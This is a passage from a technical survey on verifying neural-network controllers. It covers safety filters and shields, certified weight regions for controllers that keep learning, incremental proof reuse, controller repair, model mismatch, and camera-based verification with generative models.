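Some rules depend on the past as well as the present. A robot that has been in a chemical store may have to pass a washing station before it enters the kitchen. The shield can handle this by adding a variable to the state that records whether the robot still needs washing. The forbidden set is then "in the kitchen and still needs washing". Manganaris and colleagues describe the general version, in which engineers write requirements in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until", and a program translates them into an automaton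 that tracks the relevant history. They also describe reactive synthesis, which constructs programs that meet such requirements however their environment behaves. Engineers can use it to build shields.

A shield's table, like the grids for V, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kresse and colleagues avoid computing the whole losing set. Their program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into boxes and use one action per box. It runs a forward reachability analysis until it finds a possible failure, then looks for a different action at that step that leaves a safe continuation for every possible successor. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. If it reaches the start without finding a safe continuation, it reports the result as unknown. The corrections are built into the controller, which runs without a separate shield. ReachECO repaired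 controllers on three benchmarks, involving cruise control, docking and a car.

### What the filter does to learning

In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, the filter's interventions slowed the learning. The algorithm was on-policy, so it learned from the results of its own current actions. While the filter was in control, the data mostly recorded the effects of the filter's commands and contained little information about the learner's. An algorithm that can learn from other controllers' actions would be slowed less, provided it records the action the plant actually received.

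The filter's interventions also affect the disturbance estimate. They keep the system away from the boundary of the safe set, so the data come mostly from the interior. But the guarantee depends on the band being accurate at the boundary, where the Gaussian process has to extrapolate. The system can gather data near the boundary only by going there, which is one reason to start with a cautious set and enlarge it in stages.

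A learner that has no information about the safe set may also keep steering towards its edge, so that control switches back and forth between the learner and the filter. Akametalu and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty proportional to -log(V - c) to the learner's cost, where c is the filter's current threshold. The penalty is small well inside the set and grows without limit as the state approaches the edge. In a simulation, a cart on a one-metre track had to swing up a pole and balance it. With the penalty, the learner learned the task sooner and the filter intervened less often.

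*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter does not prevent a learner from finding the best safe policy. The plant and the filter together can be treated as a new environment in which no policy can cause a failure. A policy that takes only safe actions behaves there exactly as it would without the filter, so the best safe policy is still available. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, learners with a valid filter had no safety violations and performed at least as well as the baselines.

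The proof applies to a filter that blocks every unsafe action and nothing else, but filters in practice also block safe actions. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, the filter kept intervening during fast descents even after the drone had learned to follow its path, because the fixed band was so conservative. The verified networks from the previous section left out more than half of the safe states for the cart and the robot arm, and if the best policy passes through those states, the learner can't find it. The proof also covers only performance after unlimited training, so a filter that satisfies it may still slow learning. Finally, it assumes that the filter stays in place after training. A policy that has never experienced the consequences of its blocked actions may depend on the filter to stop them.

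### How often the safe set can be recomputed

Applying a filter is quick because the computer only looks up a value in a table, but recomputing the table is slow. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes fitting take eight times as long. The time needed to compute the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The two-second update in Fisac and colleagues' experiment was for a model with two variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the same update with four variables would take more than five hours. In Ganai and colleagues' table, neither of these two methods goes beyond four state variables. Their survey also lists an open challenge, continual learning, in which the safety analysis would have to adapt as the system changes over its lifetime.

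Forward analysis can run much more often. Rober and colleagues recomputed their boat's reachable sets ten times a second. These sets describe what the boat would do under its current controller over a limited horizon, so they can reveal a possible collision but don't supply a safe action or show that one exists.

A robot in an unfamiliar building meets a new arrangement of obstacles every few seconds, and solving for V each time would take too long. Derajić instead trains networks on solutions computed in advance. During operation, the networks turn the robot's current observations into a safety function quickly enough for the controller to use at every step. In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, this avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone, especially when obstacles were moving. Four of his five methods rely on grids for their training data,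 so they work only with low-dimensional robot models. The fifth replaces the grid with a search over extreme control inputs and handles up to 13 state variables. The networks produce only a candidate for a safe set, and it is still difficult to prove that a learned set is safe.

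## Certifying changes to the controller's own weights

A safety filter lets a network's weights change freely and overrides its unsafe actions. Engineers can instead check or restrict the changes to the weights, so that the network stays safe without a filter. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker point out in *SAFEADAPT* (2026) that a filter can hide that a network no longer acts safely on its own.

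To analyze a system whose weights change, engineers can treat the weights as part of its state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k), θ(k)), w(k))

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k)

Here θ is the list of weights and v is the learning algorithm's update to them. Engineers who don't want to model the algorithm can treat v as a disturbance and specify only the limits θ must stay within.

The main difficulty is the number of variables. Even the quadrotor's small controller has thousands of weights, far too many for a grid or for splitting each weight's range.

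### A lane-keeping car that keeps learning

The lane-keeping car steers back a tenth of its offset at each step, which multiplies the offset by a gain of 0.9. Suppose the controller now keeps learning, and the correction may drift to anything between 5% and 15% of the offset. The gain a(k) can then be anywhere in [0.85, 0.95], and

x(k+1) = a(k) x(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| at most 0.1.

In the worst case, the gain goes straight to 0.95 and the car gets a full push outwards at every step. Starting from 1 m, the greatest possible offset grows to 1.05, 1.098, 1.143, 1.185 and then 1.226 m. The forbidden set begins beyond 1.2 m, so the car can enter it at step 5.

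Now suppose the software lowers the gain to 0.916 whenever an update takes it higher. Moving an update to the nearest permitted value is called projection. From 1.2 m, the car can get no further than 0.916 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.1992 m at the next step. The interval [-1.2, 1.2] is therefore invariant under any sequence of updates, so the car stays safe. The gains from 0.85 to 0.916 form a certified parameter region, a set of weights that all provably meet a specification.

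Projection can restrict the controller more than a filter would. With a gain of 0.95, a car within 1.15 m of the centre can't pass 1.2 m at the next step, so a filter would need to act only when the car is farther out. Projection rules out that gain everywhere, even in the middle of the lane.

When a system has more than one state variable, proving that each set of weights is safe on its own doesn't always prove that switching between them is safe. Suppose one controller turns the state (a, b) into (2b, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2a). Either controller alone brings the system to (0, 0) within two steps. But if learning switches between them at every step, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keep growing without limit.

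A separate proof for each controller is enough if the weights change only between runs. An update during a run is also safe if the current state lies in the initial set of the new controller's proof and the weights then stay fixed for the rest of the run. If the weights may change at any moment, engineers need a stronger condition, such as a single invariant set shared by every controller in the region. For the car, [-1.2, 1.2] is such a set.

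### Reusing the old proof

The simplest approach is to keep the verified controller running while the learner trains a copy. Engineers verify the copy and install it only if the proof succeeds. Verification can take a long time if every proof starts from scratch, but a small update may leave most of the old proof valid.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reuse proofs that rely on branch and bound. When such a verifier can't prove a property, it splits the problem into two cases, for example with a certain ReLU on or off, and tries each separately. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases the verifier proved. The paper's tool, IVAN, stores this tree. After an update to the network, it starts from the leaves instead of repeating the attempts that failed last time. It also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds.

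In the paper's worked example with four ReLUs, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old final cases takes five, and removing the unhelpful splits reduces this to three.

Reusing the tree can't make the proof unsound. A ReLU is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the old cases still cover every possibility, and IVAN proves each of them again for the new weights. If the old tree is a poor fit for the new network, verification only takes longer.

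IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as the standard methods on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. Its largest speedup was a factor of 43. These proofs all concerned a single pass through the network. Even if closed-loop proofs became 3.8 times as fast, CORA's 33-second proof for the quadrotor would still take almost nine seconds, so a learner that updates its weights every second would have to verify several updates together.

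The saving also depends on how much the weights change. Ugare and colleagues prove that the tree stays the same if the change is small enough. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses proofs from another kind of verifier and warns that many old results no longer apply after a large change. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses the similarity between successive checks to speed up reachability methods that split the input set.

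According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most earlier work on incremental verification deals with networks that change. The paper's method keeps the network fixed and reuses information between different questions about it. This could help in a closed-loop proof, where the same network runs in every control period.

### Bounding every network that training could produce

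Verifying one update tells engineers nothing about the next. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, address this by applying forward reachability to training itself. The weights are the state, each update is a time step, and uncertainty about the training data acts as the disturbance. A typical update has the form

θ(t) = θ(t-1) - α g(t),

where g(t) is the gradient, which lists how quickly the error on a small batch of data changes with each weight. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. After each step, the method computes a set that contains every list of weights training could have reached. At the end, engineers check whether all the networks in the final set have the desired property.

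Suppose the lane-keeping car learns its gain from noisy estimates y of the ideal value, all between 0.885 and 0.915. At each step it moves a tenth of the way to the newest estimate:

a' = a - 0.1(a - y) = 0.9a + 0.1y.

If the gain starts at 0.9, it can never leave [0.885, 0.915], because each new gain is a weighted average of two numbers in that range. Every gain in the range is below 0.916, so the car is safe without projection.

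An interval program can fail to prove this because, as in the earlier steering example, it treats a and 0.1(a - y) as independent. The half-width r of its range becomes 1.1r + 0.0015 at each step instead of 0.9r + 0.0015. After eight steps the range extends past 0.916, so the proof fails. Sosnin and colleagues also consider sets that can represent some dependencies between weights. If these sets are polytopes, the program must solve several optimization problems at every step. Constraints with whole-number variables can give the tightest bounds, but the resulting problems are NP-hard.

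The method is a poor fit for a controller that learns during operation. Sosnin and colleagues designed it to analyze tampering with training data, the removal of a person's data, and privacy. In each case the method starts from a known dataset in which only a limited number of examples may change, disappear or be replaced. It also assumes that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate are fixed. Relaxing these assumptions is possible but takes more computation and loosens the bounds.

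The data a controller will collect in operation are all uncertain. The controller's weights also affect which states it visits, and therefore what data it collects. Engineers would have to declare a range for the whole stream of data, and the set of possible weights could soon become too large to certify.

### Finding a region and keeping the weights inside it

With projection, engineers first find a region of acceptable weights and then force every update to stay within it, so they don't need to predict the data. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to neural networks that learn a series of tasks, to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an earlier one.

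They call the region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weights that contains the current ones, and every member must meet a requirement on the old task, such as a minimum accuracy. The framework allows several shapes, including zonotopes, but the detailed procedure uses boxes, which give each weight its own interval:

1. Put a box around the current weights.
2. For each example from the old task, bound the network's outputs over all the weights in the box. This gives a minimum accuracy for the whole box.
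3. Widen the box while the requirement holds. If it fails, increase a penalty until the box shrinks again. Repeat steps 2 and 3, saving a copy of the box from time to time.
4. Recompute the minimum accuracy of each saved box and keep only the boxes that meet the requirement.
5. Train on the new task. After every update, move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

Step 3 is a primal-dual method, which adjusts the box and the penalty in turn. It needs a score that changes smoothly, so it uses the average probability the network gives to the correct answer. Step 4 uses the actual accuracy.

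Step 2 bounds the network's output over a set of weights for one fixed input, whereas the forward tools use fixed weights and a set of states. For example, if a tiny network computes w2 · ReLU(w1 x), with x = 1, w1 between 1.9 and 2.1, and w2 between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.76 and 1.26. For a full network, this calculation takes at most about four times as long as an ordinary pass.

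A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think the optimizer tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while almost freezing those that the next task needs. The program therefore saves several boxes, and during training it can project the weights onto the nearest box or the one with the lowest error on the current batch.

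#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any new data and any training algorithm, because the projection comes after both. It covers the expected score on the old task, averaged over the distribution that the old examples came from. Since the program has only a sample of those examples, it has to allow for sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a probability b of being wrong, the allowance is

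√( ln(1/b) / (2N) ).

For 99% confidence, engineers must subtract 3.4 percentage points from the measured minimum accuracy if they use 2,000 examples, or 10.7 points if they use 200. As in a holdout test, these examples should play no part in choosing the box.

A high expected score doesn't guarantee that a closed loop is safe, because all the failures may fall in a few critical states, as with the earlier sampling bounds. A driving network could meet a requirement to steer acceptably in 99% of logged states and still steer outwards whenever the car is more than 0.9 m from the centre, if those states make up only 1% of the log. To guarantee safety, engineers would need to replace the average with a condition on every state, such as requiring the next state to stay inside a fixed invariant set.

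#### Tests on images and text

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks with two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by one ordinary layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with four others, averaging over 100 runs:

- ordinary training, with no protection against forgetting
- elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks
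- learning without forgetting, which tries to preserve the old network's outputs
- InterContiNet, an earlier method that also confines weights to intervals.

When the network was told which task each image came from, all the methods designed to prevent forgetting worked well. Without this information, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, whether the network had to name the digit or only say whether it was odd or even. The new method remained competitive in both versions and guaranteed a minimum accuracy. InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed, which left little room for learning.

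Learning two of the digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region. InterContiNet took 70 seconds and ordinary training 16.

In tests with larger networks, the program updated only the top layers and left the rest unchanged, so its guarantees cover changes to the top layers only. For a set of photographs, it updated the classifier on top of ResNet18, a pretrained image network. The text tests used five language models to turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from them. Updating this layer on five other datasets sometimes gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline, but the program often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its original accuracy.

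### SafeAdapt: a safe action in every state

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, applies the same framework to reinforcement learning but replaces the average score with a condition on individual states. Engineers supply a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The program lists every safety-critical state, meaning a state in which at least one action is unsafe. It then looks for the largest box of weights for which the policy's preferred action is safe in all these states. While the policy learns a new task, the program clips the weights to this box after every update.

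The preferred action changes abruptly from one action to another, so the optimizer can't work with it directly and instead uses the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose three of four actions are safe and their total probability exceeds 3/4. Then at least one of them has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the preferred action is safe. With M safe actions, the threshold is M/(M+1).

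Raising the total probability of the safe actions doesn't ensure that the most likely action is safe if the total stays below the threshold. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15% and an unsafe one has 40%, the most likely action is safe. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the total for the safe actions rises from 60% to 61%, but the unsafe action becomes the most likely.

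#### Which states and which environment

The guarantee covers all the safety-critical states of the old task, under that task's rules, but not the new task. In one test environment, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and the new task puts the holes in different places. With any policy in the box, the agent avoids the holes on the old map but may fall into those on the new one.

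The guarantee also requires a finite number of states and an agent that always takes its preferred action. An agent that samples actions from the policy's probabilities, as reinforcement learning agents often do to explore during training, could still take an unsafe action.

Finally, every safety-critical state must have at least one safe action. The braking car doesn't meet this condition, because every action leads to a crash when the car is 1 length from the lorry at speed 3. One-step labels don't stop the car from reaching that state, so the method can't give a guarantee for this system. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that future work derive the labels from a shield, which could rule out such states in advance.

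When all these conditions hold, SafeAdapt proves closed-loop safety on the old task. Every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every state, so the agent always moves from one safe state to another, even if the weights change in the middle of a run. The problem with alternating controllers in the earlier example therefore doesn't arise.

#### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and EWC. In the second environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent moves around a grid, collecting good apples and avoiding poisoned ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each for Frozen Lake and 256 each for Poisoned Apple. The table shows average results after training on the new task. The original policies scored 1.00 on the old Frozen Lake tasks and 1.96 on the old Poisoned Apple task.

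| Environment | Method | Safety-critical states with a safe action (old task) | Safe runs (old task) | Reward (old task) | Reward (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
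| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

According to the paper, each average covers ten training runs. But if each run either succeeds or fails, the 8×8 figures of 0.88 and 12% fit eight runs better.

In Poisoned Apple, policies trained with all three methods avoided poisoned apples in every run on the old task. Those from unrestricted training and EWC would still take unsafe actions in some states, but the runs evidently never reached those states. SafeAdapt kept the policy safe, but its reward on the old task fell by more than half. The guarantee covers only unsafe actions, so a policy can lose its ability to do the old task and still satisfy the guarantee.

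The grids are small enough for a much simpler check. The standard Frozen Lake map has 16 squares, so engineers could run the network on every square after each update and reject any network that chose an unsafe move. This would prove the same property and might accept good networks outside the region. The region's advantage is that training can continue without a new check after every update. But to build the region, SafeAdapt must first list all the safety-critical states, which is impossible for a continuous system such as the quadrotor.

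### Why regions leave less room in deep networks and after many tasks

Small changes to many layers can add up. If each layer in a chain multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and every weight can vary by up to 10%, the chain's overall factor ranges from 0.81 to 1.21 with two layers and from 0.35 to 2.59 with ten. Keeping the ten-layer factor from rising by more than 10% would limit each weight's increase to about 1%.

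The interval calculation makes this worse because it assumes that all the units in a layer can take their worst values at once. Uncertainty in the early layers tends to grow the most because it passes through more layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the optimizer to give early layers narrower intervals, and warn that in a deep network those layers can become practically frozen. Anisimov and colleagues say that tighter methods such as CROWN could replace the interval calculation but would need more computation. They leave the effect of network size on the region for future work.

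Each new task also leaves the weights less room to change, because they must stay in the intersection of all earlier tasks' regions to protect those tasks. If each of four new tasks left a weight with 60% of its previous range, the weight would end up with about 13% of its original range.

Storing some old data helps because the program can use it to compute a new region around the latest weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried storing 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 examples. With 15,000, their method outperformed A-GEM, which also stores old data, on the version of the task where the network has to name the digit.

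Knowing something about the next task helps too. In that version, an ordinary region allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39%. When the program had some data from the second task in advance, it froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that task and reached 73%, although results varied widely between runs. Freezing 95% reduced accuracy to 7% or less. A controller that learns to cope with unexpected conditions wouldn't have data from the next task in advance.

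A certified region may contain no good solution to the new task. If the lane-keeping car needs a gain of 0.93 to drive comfortably on a new road, projection will hold the gain at 0.916. The region also covers only networks whose weights are close to the current ones. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but may put the weights far outside the region.

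### Repairing a controller that fails the check

If an update fails verification, engineers can restore the old weights or retrain. But retraining can change the controller's behaviour even in states where it was already safe. ReachECO, a repair program by Kresse and colleagues, changes only the actions involved in a possible failure. It works on controllers that use one action in each box of states, and it searches backwards from a failure for a safe alternative.

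Different failures may require different actions in the same box. ReachECO collects the alternatives it has found and uses a constraint solver to look for one action per box that satisfies every requirement. If no such choice exists, it looks for changes at earlier steps. Any controller it reports as safe has passed the forward analysis. Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO tries every action and its solver always finishes, it finds a repair whenever the over-approximation allows one.

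In tests on five cruise-control policies, ReachECO was given all the states from which a collision is unavoidable. It repaired and verified each policy in about 2 seconds and changed 8% of its actions. Alternating between retraining and verification took 25 seconds for the same kind of controller and changed 97% of its actions. Given only the states that count as a collision, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13%. In that test it tried only full braking as an alternative, because trying 11 actions over the 11 or more steps required would have taken too long.

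ReachECO also verified three controllers for a task similar to the competition's unsolved docking problem. It started from a larger initial set and followed each controller until the spacecraft had docked. The proofs took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair, one needed changes in 5 boxes, and the third needed changes in 3,309, which was less than 0.001% of its boxes. Kresse and colleagues trained these controllers themselves, so the result doesn't settle the competition's problem, which uses a different network.

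Some repairs may be unnecessary. A controller for a car avoiding two obstacles never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed the action in 39 boxes and completed the proof in 42 seconds. The simulated runs almost never entered some of those boxes, so the changes there may have prevented rare collisions or only removed false alarms.

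A repair stops being valid if the controller keeps learning. ReachECO adds a stored correction to the controller's output in each box that needs one, so if an update changes the output, the corrected action changes too. Engineers then have to repeat the analysis, and perhaps the repair, before they install the new weights.

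## When the environment does not match the model

A reachability proof is a conditional statement: if the assumptions hold, the system never enters the forbidden set. The lane-keeping car shows how suddenly the conclusion can fail. Its offset follows x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k), it starts within 1 m of the lane centre, and the forbidden set begins beyond 1.2 m. If each push w can be as large as D, where D is at least 0.1 m, the greatest possible offset after k steps is

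10D - (10D - 1) × 0.9^k.

With D = 0.12, this approaches 1.2 m but never exceeds it, so the car is safe forever. With D = 0.13, just one centimetre more per push, it is 1.195 m at step 10 and 1.206 m at step 11, so the car could fail at step 11. The computation can't detect that the bound is wrong, because it uses whatever value the engineers supply.

When an assumption is broken, the proof no longer rules out the car leaving its lane, but that doesn't mean it will. With pushes of at most 0.13 m, leaving the lane would take a long run of strong pushes in the same direction.

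Manganaris and colleagues record what each verification method in their survey assumes about the environment and the policy. For a neural controller, the assumptions concern the starting states, disturbances, equations, timing, sensors, the behaviour of others and the computer's arithmetic, and each can fail independently of the rest.

### Starting states and disturbances

Some proofs cover very few starting states. JuliaReach's quadrotor proof, for example, requires the drone to start within 4 mm of its mark in each direction, so the proof does not cover a drone placed a centimetre away.

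This assumption is the easiest to check because it applies only at startup. The software can measure the state and refuse to start if that state is outside the initial set. It has to allow for measurement error, which shrinks the usable set. A sensor accurate to 3 mm would leave JuliaReach's drone only 1 mm of room on each side.

The disturbance bound has to hold at every step. Earlier sections described two cases in which it suddenly became doubtful, when one team cut a boat's thrusters to 30% and when another switched on a fan beside a flying drone. Both systems re-estimated the disturbance from new measurements, which helps only if the system stays safe until it has collected enough of them.

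Engineers can instead declare a larger disturbance set from the start, although a push could still exceed it. For the lane-keeping car, every extra centimetre of push widens the smallest invariant interval by 10 cm on each side. To tolerate pushes of 0.15 m, the car would need 1.5 m of room on either side of the lane's centre. The controller could also steer harder, correcting 20% of the offset at each step instead of 10%. The car could then tolerate pushes of 0.24 m in the original lane, but any error in the measured offset would affect the steering twice as much.

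### Checking the equations against recorded runs

Suppose worn tyres weaken the car's response, so each step multiplies the offset by 0.92 instead of 0.9. Pushes of 0.1 m, which the original proof allows, can then take the car past 1.2 m at step 20.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found a mismatch between the specification and the simulator in a published case study on motorway driving. The simulator, highway-env, was provided for training neural controllers. They wrote a model based on the specification and proved that a car obeying certain limits never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip. But the simulator did not behave as the specification described. Even after trying to repair the inconsistencies, they found many unsafe actions in two networks trained in the simulator. A controller can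 therefore learn behaviour that suits its simulator but is unsafe under the rules used in the proof. Both the specification and the simulator may also differ from a real motorway.

Reachset conformance testing compares a model with recordings of the real system. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues described it in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (2016). In outline, engineers

1. run the real system and record its starting state, inputs and later states
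2. compute the model's reachable sets for the same start and inputs
3. check that every recorded state lies in the corresponding set, allowing for measurement error
4. if one doesn't, correct the equations or enlarge the disturbance set, then repeat the safety proof.

This is the right comparison for safety because the model only has to include the car's actual path among the possible ones, not predict it exactly. A crude model can still pass if its disturbance set is large enough.

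The test must record the car's offset frequently. Suppose the car starts in the centre and receives one push of 0.3 m and no others. Its offsets after the first three steps are 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243 m, while the model, which assumes pushes of up to 0.1 m, allows at most 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 m. The first two recordings reveal the model's error, but a test that recorded only every third step would miss it.

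A conformance test can show that a model is wrong but can't prove it right, because it checks only a finite number of recordings. If the runs are independent, engineers can use the no-violation bound from the section on sampled data to calculate an upper limit on how often new runs will leave the computed sets. That limit applies only to conditions like those recorded, so recordings from dry summer roads don't show how the car behaves on ice.

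### A pendulum with two verdicts

In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, changing only the timing reverses the result. A network applies a torque to a pendulum that starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and is moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum returns to 1 radian within half a second. They analyzed a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, while immrax assumes continuous updates. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax found a violation, in which a pendulum starting at the largest angle and speed in the initial set has not returned to 1 radian after half a second.

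Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops. A simple example shows how a controller with less recent information can do better. Suppose an object starts at an offset of 1 and the controller moves it towards zero at a speed equal to the offset. With continuous updates, the offset after one second is e^(-1), or 0.37. If the controller reads the offset only every half second, it moves the object from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, because it keeps using the older, larger offset between readings. The sampled controller would satisfy a rule that the offset must be below 0.3 after one second, but the continuous one would not. Something similar may explain the pendulum, though Sasaki and colleagues don't analyze the cause.

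Longer delays can reverse the advantage. If the controller in the example reads the offset only every 2.5 seconds, it overshoots so far that each reading is 1.5 times as large as the last, with the opposite sign.

For a digital controller, the sampled model is more realistic, but it still assumes that every reading arrives exactly on time, and a busy processor may deliver some late. Prebet and colleagues avoid this assumption by requiring only that the controller react at least once every T seconds, at intervals that may vary. The car must then always keep enough distance for a delay of T seconds, even if the computer usually reacts faster. A timer can detect a reaction that takes longer than T, but by then the proof no longer covers the car, which needs some other safe action.

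### Cameras

So far the lane-keeping controller has received its exact offset. If it used a camera instead, a verifier would need to know which images the camera can produce in each state, and no equation gives them. The state contains only an offset and a heading, but the image also depends on the position of the sun, rain, skid marks, worn paint and dirt on the lens, so the same state can produce an enormous number of images. Even if engineers added these conditions to the state, they would still need a formula for how each one changes every pixel.

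Engineers also cannot just declare a set of possible images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this would mean defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. If engineers let every pixel take any value, the set would include pictures that no camera would ever take, and the controller might do almost anything in response. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is still no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

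#### Generated images

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. They trained it as the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator's inputs were an aircraft's position and heading on a runway and two random numbers, called latents, that account for other variation. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing closed-loop methods can analyze it.

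They used this model to prove that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but the camera may take images outside that set. The training data were 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of one runway.

To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. Large distances mean that the generator leaves out part of what the camera records. One of the simplified generators they tried showed signs of mode collapse, producing too little variety. Less variety makes the controller's task easier and may make a proof easier too, so a proof can succeed because the generator is poor.

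In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latents, so their model draws exactly one image per state. They argue that latents have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images the camera never takes. In four simulated tasks, the bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Paths computed with the model differed from those computed with the real simulator images by at most 0.8% of the state range in three of the tasks, and by 4.45% in the fourth, a braking car.

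Those differences are averages over 20 starting states, so they don't bound the worst case. Part of the gain in precision comes from leaving out real variation. If a low sun changes the picture without changing the state, a model with one image per state can't represent that change.

#### A world model with weather

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but gives each latent a physical meaning, such as a range of lighting conditions. A set of latents then corresponds to a set of conditions an engineer can describe. The paper calls the image generator a world model, a term for a learned model of what a system will observe.

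They tested it on a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and they divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak, who introduced the benchmark in 2025 with a GAN in place of the camera.

| Camera model | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
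| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure resolved every greyscale cell. More than half of its proofs for these cells needed backward analysis, which showed that the car could not reach the obstacle in the remaining time from any state in the forward set at an intermediate step. For the colour model, 1,822 of the unresolved cells had not yet been analysed. Many of the unsafe cells are unsafe regardless of the network, because even at the model's hardest braking, 7.93 m/s², a car would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states.

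The model lets the conditions change independently at every step, so the light could jump from one extreme to the other every 0.05 seconds. This assumption is cautious but makes proofs harder. The choice of network also affects how much can be verified. For the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. The original estimates distances more than twice as accurately, but in about 10 GPU-hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the replacement.

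The world model was more accurate than the GANs on held-out images and had up to 130 times fewer parameters. But those images came from a simulator, and nothing formally guarantees that the model matches the camera it replaces. The proofs therefore apply only to a car whose camera produces exactly the images the model generates.

#### Probabilities of misreading

Another approach leaves out the images and models only the perception network's mistakes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They divided headings into three ranges and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes one range for another, gave the following probabilities:

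| True range | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

They combined these probabilities with similar ones for position and with simple models of the aircraft and controller to form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. A standard program can compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the model depends on the number of ranges, not on the network or the images.

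The zero in the table shows a weakness of such estimates. None of the 2,101 images in range 1 was read as range 2, but the mistake may still be possible. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also experimented with confidence intervals for the final probability.

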